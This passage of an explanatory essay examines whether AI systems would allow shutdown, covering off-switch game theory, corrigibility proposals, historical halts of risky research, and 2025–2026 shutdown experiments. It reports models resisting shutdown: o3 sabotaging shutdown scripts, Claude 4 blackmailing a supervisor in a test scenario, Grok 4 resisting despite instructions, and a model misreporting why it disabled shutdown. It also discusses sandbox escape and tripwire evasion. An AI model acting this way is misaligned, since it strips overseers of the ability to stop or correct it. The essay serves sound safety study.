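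### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what kind of machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their game has two players, a human and a robot, and the robot is considering some action. It moves first and has three options:

- it can act at once, bypassing the human;
- it can announce the action and wait, in which case the human either allows it or switches the robot off;
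- it can switch itself off.

The action's value to the human may be positive or negative, and switching off is worth 0. Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. The human knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot is unsure.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once gives 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If the robot waits and the human never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. The average is then 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot gains 4 by deferring, which is the expected harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it always gains something if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. It gains because her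 decision gives it information about what she wants, and waiting does not reduce the action's value.

Real people make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *p*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring gives 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *p*) − 0.2 × 20 × *p*, or 8 − 12*p*. That is more than the 4 the robot expects from acting without deferring only when *p* is below one third. If the human decides by tossing a coin, deferring gives 2, halfway between acting and switching off, because her choice carries no information. The robot would then have a reason to stop her from using the switch.

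The robot's confidence matters as much as the human's reliability. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20, and only the robot's estimate of how likely the action is to be harmful changes.

| Chance of harm, as the robot sees it | Acting at once | Deferring to an unerring human | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
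| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of its goal has no reason to defer to anyone who ever errs. Sometimes it is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. Human errors do less harm in their model than under a fixed *p*, because the human errs mostly when little is at stake, but the same trade-off appears. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

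The robot does this calculation with its own beliefs, which is a problem for the shutdown claim. If the real chance of harm is 20% but the robot puts it at 1%, it will bypass any human it expects to be wrong more than 2% of the time. People most need to stop a system that is confidently mistaken, but in the game such a system has little reason to let them. Making the robot as unsure as possible doesn't solve this, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless to them. In the paper's simulations, this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from.

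The result also requires that asking the human does not reduce the payoff. In the example above, a robot would act at once if waiting reduced the payoff by more than 4. The human's decision must also be the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Otherwise, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn, the robot might disable the switch, learn from another source, and then decide for itself.

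The human in the original game also knows everything the robot knows, which is unlikely when engineers supervise a system that reads faster than they do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely.

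| | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New operating system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, her best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average of (0 + 0 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-style code without asking and waits only when the code is new-style, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. The best policy for both of them therefore sometimes has the assistant act without asking her, even though it shares her goals completely and she makes no mistakes.

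The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the human everything it has seen. Partial fixes are less dependable. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, or the assistant less, makes the assistant defer less often. Better monitoring may help a developer spot danger, but it doesn't necessarily give the system more reason to accept being switched off.

### Attempts to build in obedience

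Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues defined the term more strictly in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. Under their definition, a corrigible system must tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should tend to repair broken safety measures, and must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

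They tried adding something to a machine's ordinary goal so that it would accept shutdown but otherwise behave the same. A simple example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a machine expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it keeps running and 0 if someone switches it off. It then has a reason to resist shutdown. If its designers add a bonus of 15 for shutdown, it has a reason to press the switch itself or provoke someone into pressing it. A bonus of exactly 10 removes both reasons and makes the machine indifferent to shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this indifference was the best result in the 2015 paper. But an indifferent machine has no reason to repair a broken switch or to keep the switch working when it builds a new version of itself, so it doesn't meet the definition.

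A machine can also obey a shutdown command without ending the danger. *Human Control* (2023) formally defines the decision to obey and the shutdown as separate events, and counts the shutdown only if any subagents the system has created are also off.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that the difficulty isn't limited to any particular choice of bonus. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Suppose the agent values running at 10 and shutdown at 0, and the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one. The expected values of these options are 5, 9 and 1, so it tries to prevent a press. If the values of running and shutdown were reversed, it would try to cause one.

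Thornley's first theorem shows that an agent meeting six conditions will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it ranks running above shutdown, and will reliably cause the press if it ranks shutdown above running. Under these conditions, the agent's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer, and its rankings are consistent with each other. It favours higher chances of better prospects, and it is indifferent to exchanging one prospect for another that it ranks equal. It plans by predicting its own later choices, and it judges tampering with the button only by the results.

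Thorstad accepts the proof but doubts that it describes the case that matters, in which people ask the machine to stop. Thornley's model includes no such request. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when asked because being asked changes what he prefers. Similarly, an urgent order from engineers to stop would be evidence that carrying on might be disastrous, and a machine that cared about people would take it into account, much as the robot does in the off-switch game. Such a machine might also object to tampering after a request, which would break Thornley's last condition. Thornley argues that nobody knows how to build machines that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that his dog doesn't always do what he wants either, but isn't a danger to him.

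Thorstad is right that a machine can have somewhat wrong goals and still respect an urgent request. But the shutdown claim is about prototypes that have already turned out to be dangerous, so researchers would have less reason than usual to assume such a system cares about what they want.

Thornley's own solution is to build an agent that follows a principle he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a whole course of events, and the agent ranks two of them only if they last equally long, so it doesn't compare running with shutdown. This differs from the indifference of 2015, which is an exact tie that any small change would break. An extra pound of salary won't usually settle the choice for someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in law. Similarly, a POST agent would not give up even a little of what it values to run for longer.

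Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, tested the idea by training agents in small grid worlds. An agent moves from square to square, collecting coins until time runs out, and can step on a button that extends the game. The researchers' reward encourages the agent to choose at random between a short game and a long one, and to collect as many coins as possible in whichever it gets. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

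Thorstad objects that this way of making agents safe gives up a lot of reward. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent extends the game and collects 100. A neutral agent chooses between them with equal probability and averages 50.5, and the gap grows with the size of the prize. Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday one, since it compares an agent only with others whose games are equally long. The loss matters for the shutdown claim because a developer in a race would have to accept it while rivals might not. Others have tried to combine the two approaches. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for machines that are both unsure of what people want and unable to rank every pair of options.

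### A machine whose goal is to shut down

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks self-preservation is a fundamental problem for any plan to assess an AI system and shut it down if it proves too capable. By the time people recognise the danger, the system may already be able to stop them from shutting it down. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) therefore explores giving the system the main goal of being shut down.

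*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent from a 2016 paper that receives a negative reward in every state except shutdown, where it receives zero. The agent switches itself off at the first opportunity, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful. Conitzer proposes making the off switch so hard to reach that only a system powerful enough to be dangerous could get to it. Such a system would turn itself off, while a weaker one would pursue a second goal of doing useful work.

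In his design, the system sits inside two nested sandboxes, with the off switch between them. Developers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability would also let the system out of the inner one quickly. For example, if they fear that a system could manipulate people, they might set it puzzles about what other people are thinking, which are easier than real manipulation, and open the inner sandbox when it solves them. Engineers already use tripwires to detect dangerous behaviour, but a deceptive system would try to avoid them, whereas a system in this design would have a reason to set them off.

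Conitzer doubts his own proposal for several reasons. The system might choose a destructive way of shutting down, or first create other AI systems to make sure that it stays off. It might spend all its time looking for the switch, although he thinks developers could prevent this. Or it might find the switch only after years, when people had come to depend on it.

He also asks what people would do after the valve had worked. They might study what happened and learn something that made it safe to continue, or they might just turn the system back on and make the switch a bit harder to reach, which would defeat the purpose. He imagines developers doing this repeatedly to get the system back to work, in an arms race over who will accept the most risk.

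To show how much the idea takes for granted, Conitzer sketches an informal theorem. People will never create a dangerous AI system if, for every dangerous level of ability, four things are true:

- some lower level is enough to get out of the inner sandbox;
- developers at some point build a system between the two levels, and finish evaluating it before they try a stronger one;
- that system gets out and presses the switch immediately;
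- people then stop creating stronger systems.

The proof takes one sentence because the conclusion follows directly from the assumptions. These are close to the five conditions behind the original shutdown claim, since the last assumption has to cover every developer. The valve would make some of these conditions easier to meet, mainly by giving the system a reason to reveal what it can do, but it does nothing to make people stop.

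### What the models leave out

In all these models, the machine has the goal its designer wrote down, or at least one that can be stated mathematically. Developers of large AI models can't install goals so directly. They train a network until it behaves well, and the trained network may pursue a goal they didn't intend. Conitzer gives the example of a system trained to complete every objective it receives. If an operator told it to shut down if possible and otherwise do useful work, it might finish the work before shutting down.

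This gap weakens both the alarming and the reassuring results. A trained model need not be either the single-minded maximiser that prevents shutdown in the power-seeking theorems or the modest robot that prefers to keep its off switch, and the mathematics doesn't show which it resembles more.

The models also give people unusually little temptation to let a harmful action proceed. In the off-switch game, the human presses the switch whenever the action would be bad for her, and she has no other interest in the outcome. Suppose instead that the action would harm the public by 20 units but benefit the developer by 5. A robot that serves the developer and defers to him perfectly will announce the action and wait, and he will tell it to go ahead. Conitzer argues more generally that a system that accepts shutdown protects people only if they can judge when to shut it down and then act on that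 judgment, and that they may prefer to keep enjoying its benefits. The game also ends when the human presses the switch, but a developer can restart a stopped run.

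## How scientists and engineers have halted other dangerous work

The off-switch game assumes that a person who sees harm coming will press the switch. Other technologies provide some evidence of when people do. Biologists have several times stopped experiments they thought might be dangerous, while engineers and managers in other fields have carried on despite warnings.

| Work | Who saw the danger | Who could stop it | How long the halt lasted | What ended the halt |
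|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving genes between species, 1974 | Biologists in the field | The biologists, by agreement | About 7 months | A conference agreed on precautions |
| Making bird flu spread between mammals, 2012 | Government advisers and other scientists | The researchers and their funders | 1 year | The researchers declared its aims met |
| Making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, 2014 | Scientists and officials, after unrelated accidents | The US government, for work it paid for | Just over 3 years | A new review procedure |
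| Building mirror-image bacteria, 2024 | Biologists, some of them working towards it | The biologists and their funders | Still in force in October 2026 | |
| The first atomic test, 1945 | A physicist on the project | The project's leaders | No halt | |
| Launching the shuttle Challenger, 1986 | Engineers at the company that made its boosters | Managers at the company and at NASA | None before the launch, 32 months after it | A redesign |
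| Knight Capital's trading program, 2012 | Nobody until it was trading | The firm's own staff | No halt for 45 minutes | |

### Gene splicing and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, making what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg put the experiment off.

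In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and those that would give them DNA from animal viruses. The signatories had no power to enforce this, but other researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, for example by using weakened bacteria that wouldn't survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued similar rules for its grant holders in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as laboratories gained experience without the accidents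 people had feared.

This precedent gives some support to the claim that researchers would shut down dangerous AI. Biologists noticed a possible danger in their own work before it had hurt anyone, stopped without being ordered to, and persuaded their rivals to stop too. But stopping was easy because few laboratories could do the experiments, hardly any company had money at stake, and everyone expected to start again soon. The case is therefore little evidence that people would permanently give up work on which they had spent billions.

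### Two pauses and a ban in virus research

By late 2011 two research groups had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study how flu spreads among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) recounts the dispute that followed. The US government's biosecurity advisers, whose recommendations were not binding, first wanted the groups to leave certain details out of their papers. They later supported publishing both papers in full, one of them by a vote of only 12 to 6.

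In January 2012 the leaders of the two groups, Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, and 37 colleagues announced a voluntary 60-day pause. The altered viruses already existed, so the pause could prevent only further work. It was not entirely spontaneous, since Fouchier acknowledged that the organisers were worried the government might step in, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), a report by CIDRAP News, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. Michael Osterholm, one of the government's advisers, welcomed the pause but thought it overambitious to expect an international plan within 60 days.

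The researchers extended the pause to a year, and then all 39 original signatories agreed to end it. In their letter, *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, they argued that a virus able to spread between mammals might emerge in nature anyway, so the benefits of studying one outweighed the risks. The researchers had therefore judged for themselves that their own work could safely resume, a month before NIH issued its rules for funding such experiments.

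The US government imposed the next halt in 2014, after its laboratories reported a series of accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax that they believed was dead, found smallpox samples that should have been removed or destroyed decades earlier, and contaminated a mild strain of flu with H5N1. None of these accidents involved viruses that scientists had deliberately made more dangerous, but in October the White House stopped funding research likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily among mammals or cause worse disease in them. Such work is one kind of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Agencies could make exceptions only for research urgently necessary for public health or national security.

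It is hard to say how much work stopped. NIH's infectious-disease institute wrote to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), the institute could not establish with certainty which projects were paused. People also disagree about what the pause should have covered. In one NIH-funded study at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, researchers gave a bat coronavirus the spike proteins of other coronaviruses, and the altered virus could infect human cells. Some critics say the pause should have applied. Others reply that the original virus could also infect human cells, so the change had not made it more transmissible. NIH reportedly concluded that the study fell outside the pause. A halt defined by an experiment's likely results depends on someone's prediction,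 which in this case came from the funder.

The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects before funding them. A presidential order suspended funding again in May 2025, and in July 2026 the government announced a ban on federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) notes that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Their critics got a lasting restriction about fourteen years after the first pause, though it may still change. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the ban is so broad that it will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

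AI developers could benefit from a rule like one in the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). A lead researcher who finds that a federally funded project may meet the definition of dangerous research must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours. Someone who fails to recognise and report such work can lose federal research funding for up to five years. The person closest to the experiment therefore has the authority and a reason to stop it, whereas the engineer who reads the logs at an AI company may have neither. But the ban covers only work that the government funds, and officials acknowledge that they would need a new law to stop all such research by private organisations.

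### Mirror life, where scientists stopped before they could build it

Many molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life uses almost exclusively one form of each. A mirror organism would have all of them reversed. Nobody has made one, and the ability to do so is probably at least a decade away, according to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria, might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. It could then spread through people, animals and plants, and most existing antibiotics would not work against it.

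A group of scientists warned of the danger of mirror cells in the journal Science in 1992, but funders continued to see building one as an interesting challenge. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million in 2019 to researchers who hoped to build mirror cells and use them safely. The synthetic biologists Kate Adamala and John Glass had begun working towards one around 2018. In December 2024 they and 36 other scientists called for an end to efforts to create mirror life unless compelling evidence emerged that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass describe themselves as passionate defenders of scientific freedom who do not call for bans lightly. Several of the other 36 had also regarded a mirror organism as a long-term goal until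 their own analysis changed their minds.

These scientists stopped dangerous work, as the shutdown claim expects AI researchers to do, but they stopped before there was a prototype that could misbehave. They relied on a 299-page technical report that drew on established biology. They didn't wait for a prototype because by then it might be too late. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a 2026 report by the research organisation RAND, argues that there are few reliable early warning signs and that the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible. Mirror life is therefore good evidence that researchers can stop, but it is poor support for a plan to build something dangerous first and see how it behaves.

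Mirror life was also easier to give up than most technologies. The flu researchers could argue that their virus might arise naturally, but evolution cannot turn ordinary life into mirror life because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once. The main benefit suggested for mirror bacteria is making mirror molecules for medicines, and chemists can make those without a living organism.

By early 2026 the scientists who issued the warning believed nobody was still trying to create mirror bacteria. Think Global Health reported that nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement against creating them after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025. Several American funders had said they would not fund such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a worldwide moratorium. The US funding ban of July 2026 covers mirror organisms in a footnote. Scientists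 met again in Singapore at the end of September, but there is still no binding global ban. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that many of the restrictions don't cover privately funded work.

Meanwhile, the parts of a mirror organism are getting easier to make. The United Nations' scientific advisory board, quoted by BBC Science Focus, warned in March 2026 that laboratories had already built enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material, and that further progress could let more people attempt a mirror organism. Researchers disagree about what to forbid. Some would ban making a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because it would be a large step towards a living mirror cell, while others want one for making drugs. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image biological systems, told Chemistry World (*Pause work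 on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*) that he supported caution but didn't expect anyone to make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. If he is right, the halt has so far required little sacrifice, because nobody able to build a mirror bacterium has yet had to decide against it.

### Calculating the risk and going ahead

The physicists who built the atomic bomb faced a danger they could not safely test. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and the work continued. The project's leaders held the first test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945.

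Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculations in report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were always greater, so the reaction would die out. But they said the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that further work was highly desirable. The report is dated August 1946, more than a year after Trinity.

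They were right, and going ahead after a careful analysis isn't the same as ignoring a warning. A rule requiring people to stop whenever anyone imagined a catastrophe would stop nearly everything. Still, the people who checked the calculation belonged to the project and worked in secret during a war. Such calculations can also be wrong. In 1954 American weapon designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released 15 million because they had misjudged how one form of lithium in the bomb would behave.

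### How warning signs came to seem normal

Before the Challenger launch, NASA had physical evidence as well as calculations. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to reach them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a ring, and they found damage again after several later flights. Each time, engineers and managers studied the damage, found reasons to believe enough safety margin remained, and classified it as an acceptable risk.

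The sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, calls this process the normalisation of deviance. People accept a small departure from what they had considered safe, and nothing terrible happens. They come to expect it, so the next departure has to be larger to alarm them. Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed the rules, and that the official reviews that should have caught the problem gave each new step a technical justification. She rejects the common explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

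On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA to wait for warmer weather because the rings would seal less well in the cold. NASA's managers challenged the evidence, pointing out that rings had also been damaged on a warm day. Thiokol's managers then conferred among themselves, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that evening they had to prove that it was unsafe, and they could not.

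Better use of the existing data would have helped them. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found ring damage on only 3 of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66°F (19°C) or above, but on all 4 flights at 63°F (17°C) or below. In the discussion before the launch, people had compared only the flights with damage, so they missed the pattern. NASA halted the shuttle programme for 32 months, but only after seven people had died.

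The same drift could happen at an AI company. Suppose a test system breaks a minor rule during an evaluation, and the developer investigates, finds no harm and continues. If the next system breaks a slightly more important rule, the developer will probably compare it with the last system rather than with the original standard. Developers can guard against this by writing down in advance what would require a stop, although NASA also had written standards and reinterpreted them as the flights went on.

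### A firm that wanted to stop and could not

Knight Capital did not have to weigh a warning against a schedule, as NASA did, but it still took 45 minutes to stop its faulty trading program. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, explained the delay in a 2013 order. A technician had failed to copy the new software to one of eight servers, which was still running old code that the firm no longer used. Before trading began, Knight's computers sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning an error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

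Once the faulty orders began, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made those servers repeat the same mistake. Knight lost more than $460 million. On Rough Type, Carr argues that such systems are dangerous partly because their code is invisible to the people who depend on it. Knight's staff could see the damage on the market almost at once, but they didn't know which part of their system was causing it, and they had no rehearsed way to cut the whole system off from the market while they found out. An AI developer running many agents on many machines could have the same difficulty, even if none of the agents resisted.

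### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

Most of the halts so far concern a single experiment or field. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* takes a wider view. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have fallen directly on them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of them:

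- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention to cool the planet, might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even most of the research.
- Many countries have blocked or slowed nuclear power, and safety rules in the United States have made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by other means.

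People can therefore forgo very large benefits, sometimes for decades. AI Impacts attributes much of this restraint to social norms backed by regulation. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission might lose its standing in medicine altogether, which would hurt it more than a fine. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something good. In a young field, a few respected scientists can strongly influence whether research goes ahead. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

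The technologies that these forces stop are not always the ones that most need stopping. AI Impacts thinks that the nuclear safety rules are gravely mistaken and that releasing vaccines earlier would have saved many thousands of lives. Countries can also violate norms in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it continued to develop biological weapons.

AI Impacts also has doubts about its own evidence. The benefits of nuclear power or faster vaccines would have gone largely to the public, so it is unclear whether any one company or official gave up very much. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of the value they create. AI is also no longer a young field that a few scientists could steer. An inspector may find it hard to tell a data centre that is training a dangerous model from one that is updating a search engine. A country that builds half as many nuclear plants roughly halves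 its nuclear waste, but a single very capable AI system might endanger everyone, so restraint as strong as that on nuclear power might still be too weak.

### Hindsight and resistance

These cases don't show how often people stop in time. AI Impacts found its examples by brainstorming, asking around and choosing the promising ones, which is a sensible way to learn how restraint works but not how common it is. People remember Challenger because it exploded, but few remember the flights on which managers accepted a similar risk and the crew came home. A scientist who quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves nothing for historians to find. The biological cases also influenced one another. The organisers of the 2012 flu pause partly copied the recombinant DNA moratorium, and the opponents of mirror life returned to Asilomar for their own meeting, so these cases look more like one profession's tradition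 than independent evidence of how people behave.

AI developers have begun to pause some of their own work, but they lack the fifty years of practice that biologists have. Biologists needed more than one attempt to halt dangerous work, and their early pauses ended as soon as they agreed on rules or lost patience. The claim that researchers would shut down dangerous AI holds only if a halt lasts until someone has fixed the danger, which could take much longer than a conference or a review.

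The technologies in these cases also couldn't act to avoid being stopped. A virus can spread and mutate, but it can't recognise a laboratory inspection and behave differently until the inspectors leave.

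## Experiments on shutdown and on what safety tests reveal

AI models can interfere with the switch meant to stop them, and they can sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often models do each of these things and how fast they are gaining the skills to do harm outside a laboratory. That speed affects how long developers have to notice a danger while a system is still weak.

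### Whether models let people switch them off

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, described the best-known shutdown experiment in July 2025. Its researchers gave each model a set of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer it was running on. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the set unfinished, or disable the shutdown and carry on. OpenAI's o3, then the company's most capable model, sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs.

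The researchers then told the models to allow the shutdown. Even so, OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged it in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time once they had the instruction, while Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never resisted, with or without it. A result of no resistance in 100 runs still leaves some doubt, because a model that resists 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of complying in all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰).

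The result fits Omohundro's argument that a machine with a goal has a reason to stay on, since o3 could not finish the problems once the computer was off. But a model might also resist because it has learned to value its own survival, or because it imitates stories about machines that do. To investigate, the researchers warned the models that this computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if it was shut down. Resistance rose substantially in every model they tested this way. Palisade doesn't treat this as proof of a survival drive, because the warning is implausible and the models probably recognised it as fiction.

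The models' own explanations didn't establish why they disabled the shutdown. In many runs a model acknowledged disabling it and wrote that it did so to finish the task. In others it wrote that it had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when it had been instructed to do the opposite. Palisade could not check these accounts against the models' full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders.

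### A task and a shutdown order at the same time

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) offer a simpler explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They argue that the models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing, and that nothing made clear which took priority. They work on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs. The team built its own version of the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning it could read, and ran each variant 1,000 times.

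| What the instructions covered | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| The maths problems only | 7% |
| The problems, and allowing a shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with the shutdown taking priority | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model would replace Gemini | 100% |
| The problems, with the shutdown notice arriving only after Gemini had finished them | 100% |

The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even looking around the computer before complying, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown over 500 runs.

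Gemini's written reasoning supports this explanation. In 89% of the runs where it was told to allow the shutdown but did not comply at once, its reasoning included the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge. One member of the team compares the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game early may well assume that the real puzzle is how to get the key anyway.

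Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. Codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs even when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown if its task was unfinished. This was higher than the original 12% mainly because Palisade had moved the instruction into the part of the prompt reserved for developers. Palisade doesn't know why this made the models less obedient, since OpenAI trains them to put developers' instructions ahead of users'. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own experiment, it worked less well than theirs.

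They conclude that the experiment points to accidents caused by unclear instructions and provides little evidence that models have an agenda of their own. This only partly reassures anyone who expects researchers to shut down a dangerous system. People usually stop an agent in the middle of a task, so the task and the shutdown order normally conflict. A developer could tell every agent in advance that a shutdown order comes first. That seems to have worked on the models of 2025, provided the developer worded the instruction well enough.

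A reader of the post objects that the clarified instructions show only that today's models give more weight to an explicit order than to staying on. The same reasoning could lead a model to do other unwanted things that nobody thought to forbid, and the reader expects training on longer tasks to strengthen that reasoning. A member of the team replies that a model which adopts whatever goal people give it is much safer than one with a lasting goal of its own, because people can also give the first kind limits. The maths experiment can't show which kind future models will be.

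Another reader cites a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models with access to fictional company emails resisted replacement without being given conflicting instructions. As Thorstad describes one version, Claude 4 could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m., and it threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most models still resorted to blackmail when Anthropic gave them no explicit goal and told them that their replacement would have the same aims. Anthropic suspected a combination of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about what the company needed, and suspicion of the set-up. Conflicting instructions may therefore explain the maths experiment but not every case of resistance.

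Thorstad also reports a larger study of thirteen models, which Palisade's researchers published in 2026. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88–95% of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction also said that shutdown took priority over all others. Thorstad considers this weak evidence that an AI would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake. The study covered a single task in which nothing serious could go wrong, one model accounted for most of the resistance that continued after the instruction to comply, and clearer instructions might have removed the rest. These are good reasons not to extrapolate from the high rates. But if every developer has to be able to stop its own prototype, it isn't very reassuring that one model in thirteen often resisted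 even when told to comply.

In the maths experiments, the off switch was a program on the computer the model was using. Developers normally stop a run from outside, so to prevent this a model would have to interfere with a separate, better protected system. The experiments show whether a model will tamper with a switch it can reach, but not whether it could keep its developer from ending a run. Palisade itself wrote in July 2025 that models at the time posed no significant threat, because they could not form and carry out long-term plans.

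### How newer models respond to restrictions

A shutdown order is an extreme restriction, and developers now test whether their models accept milder ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety document published with the company's flagship model in September 2026, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the tests without the outer safeguards it adds to released products, to see how the models themselves behave.

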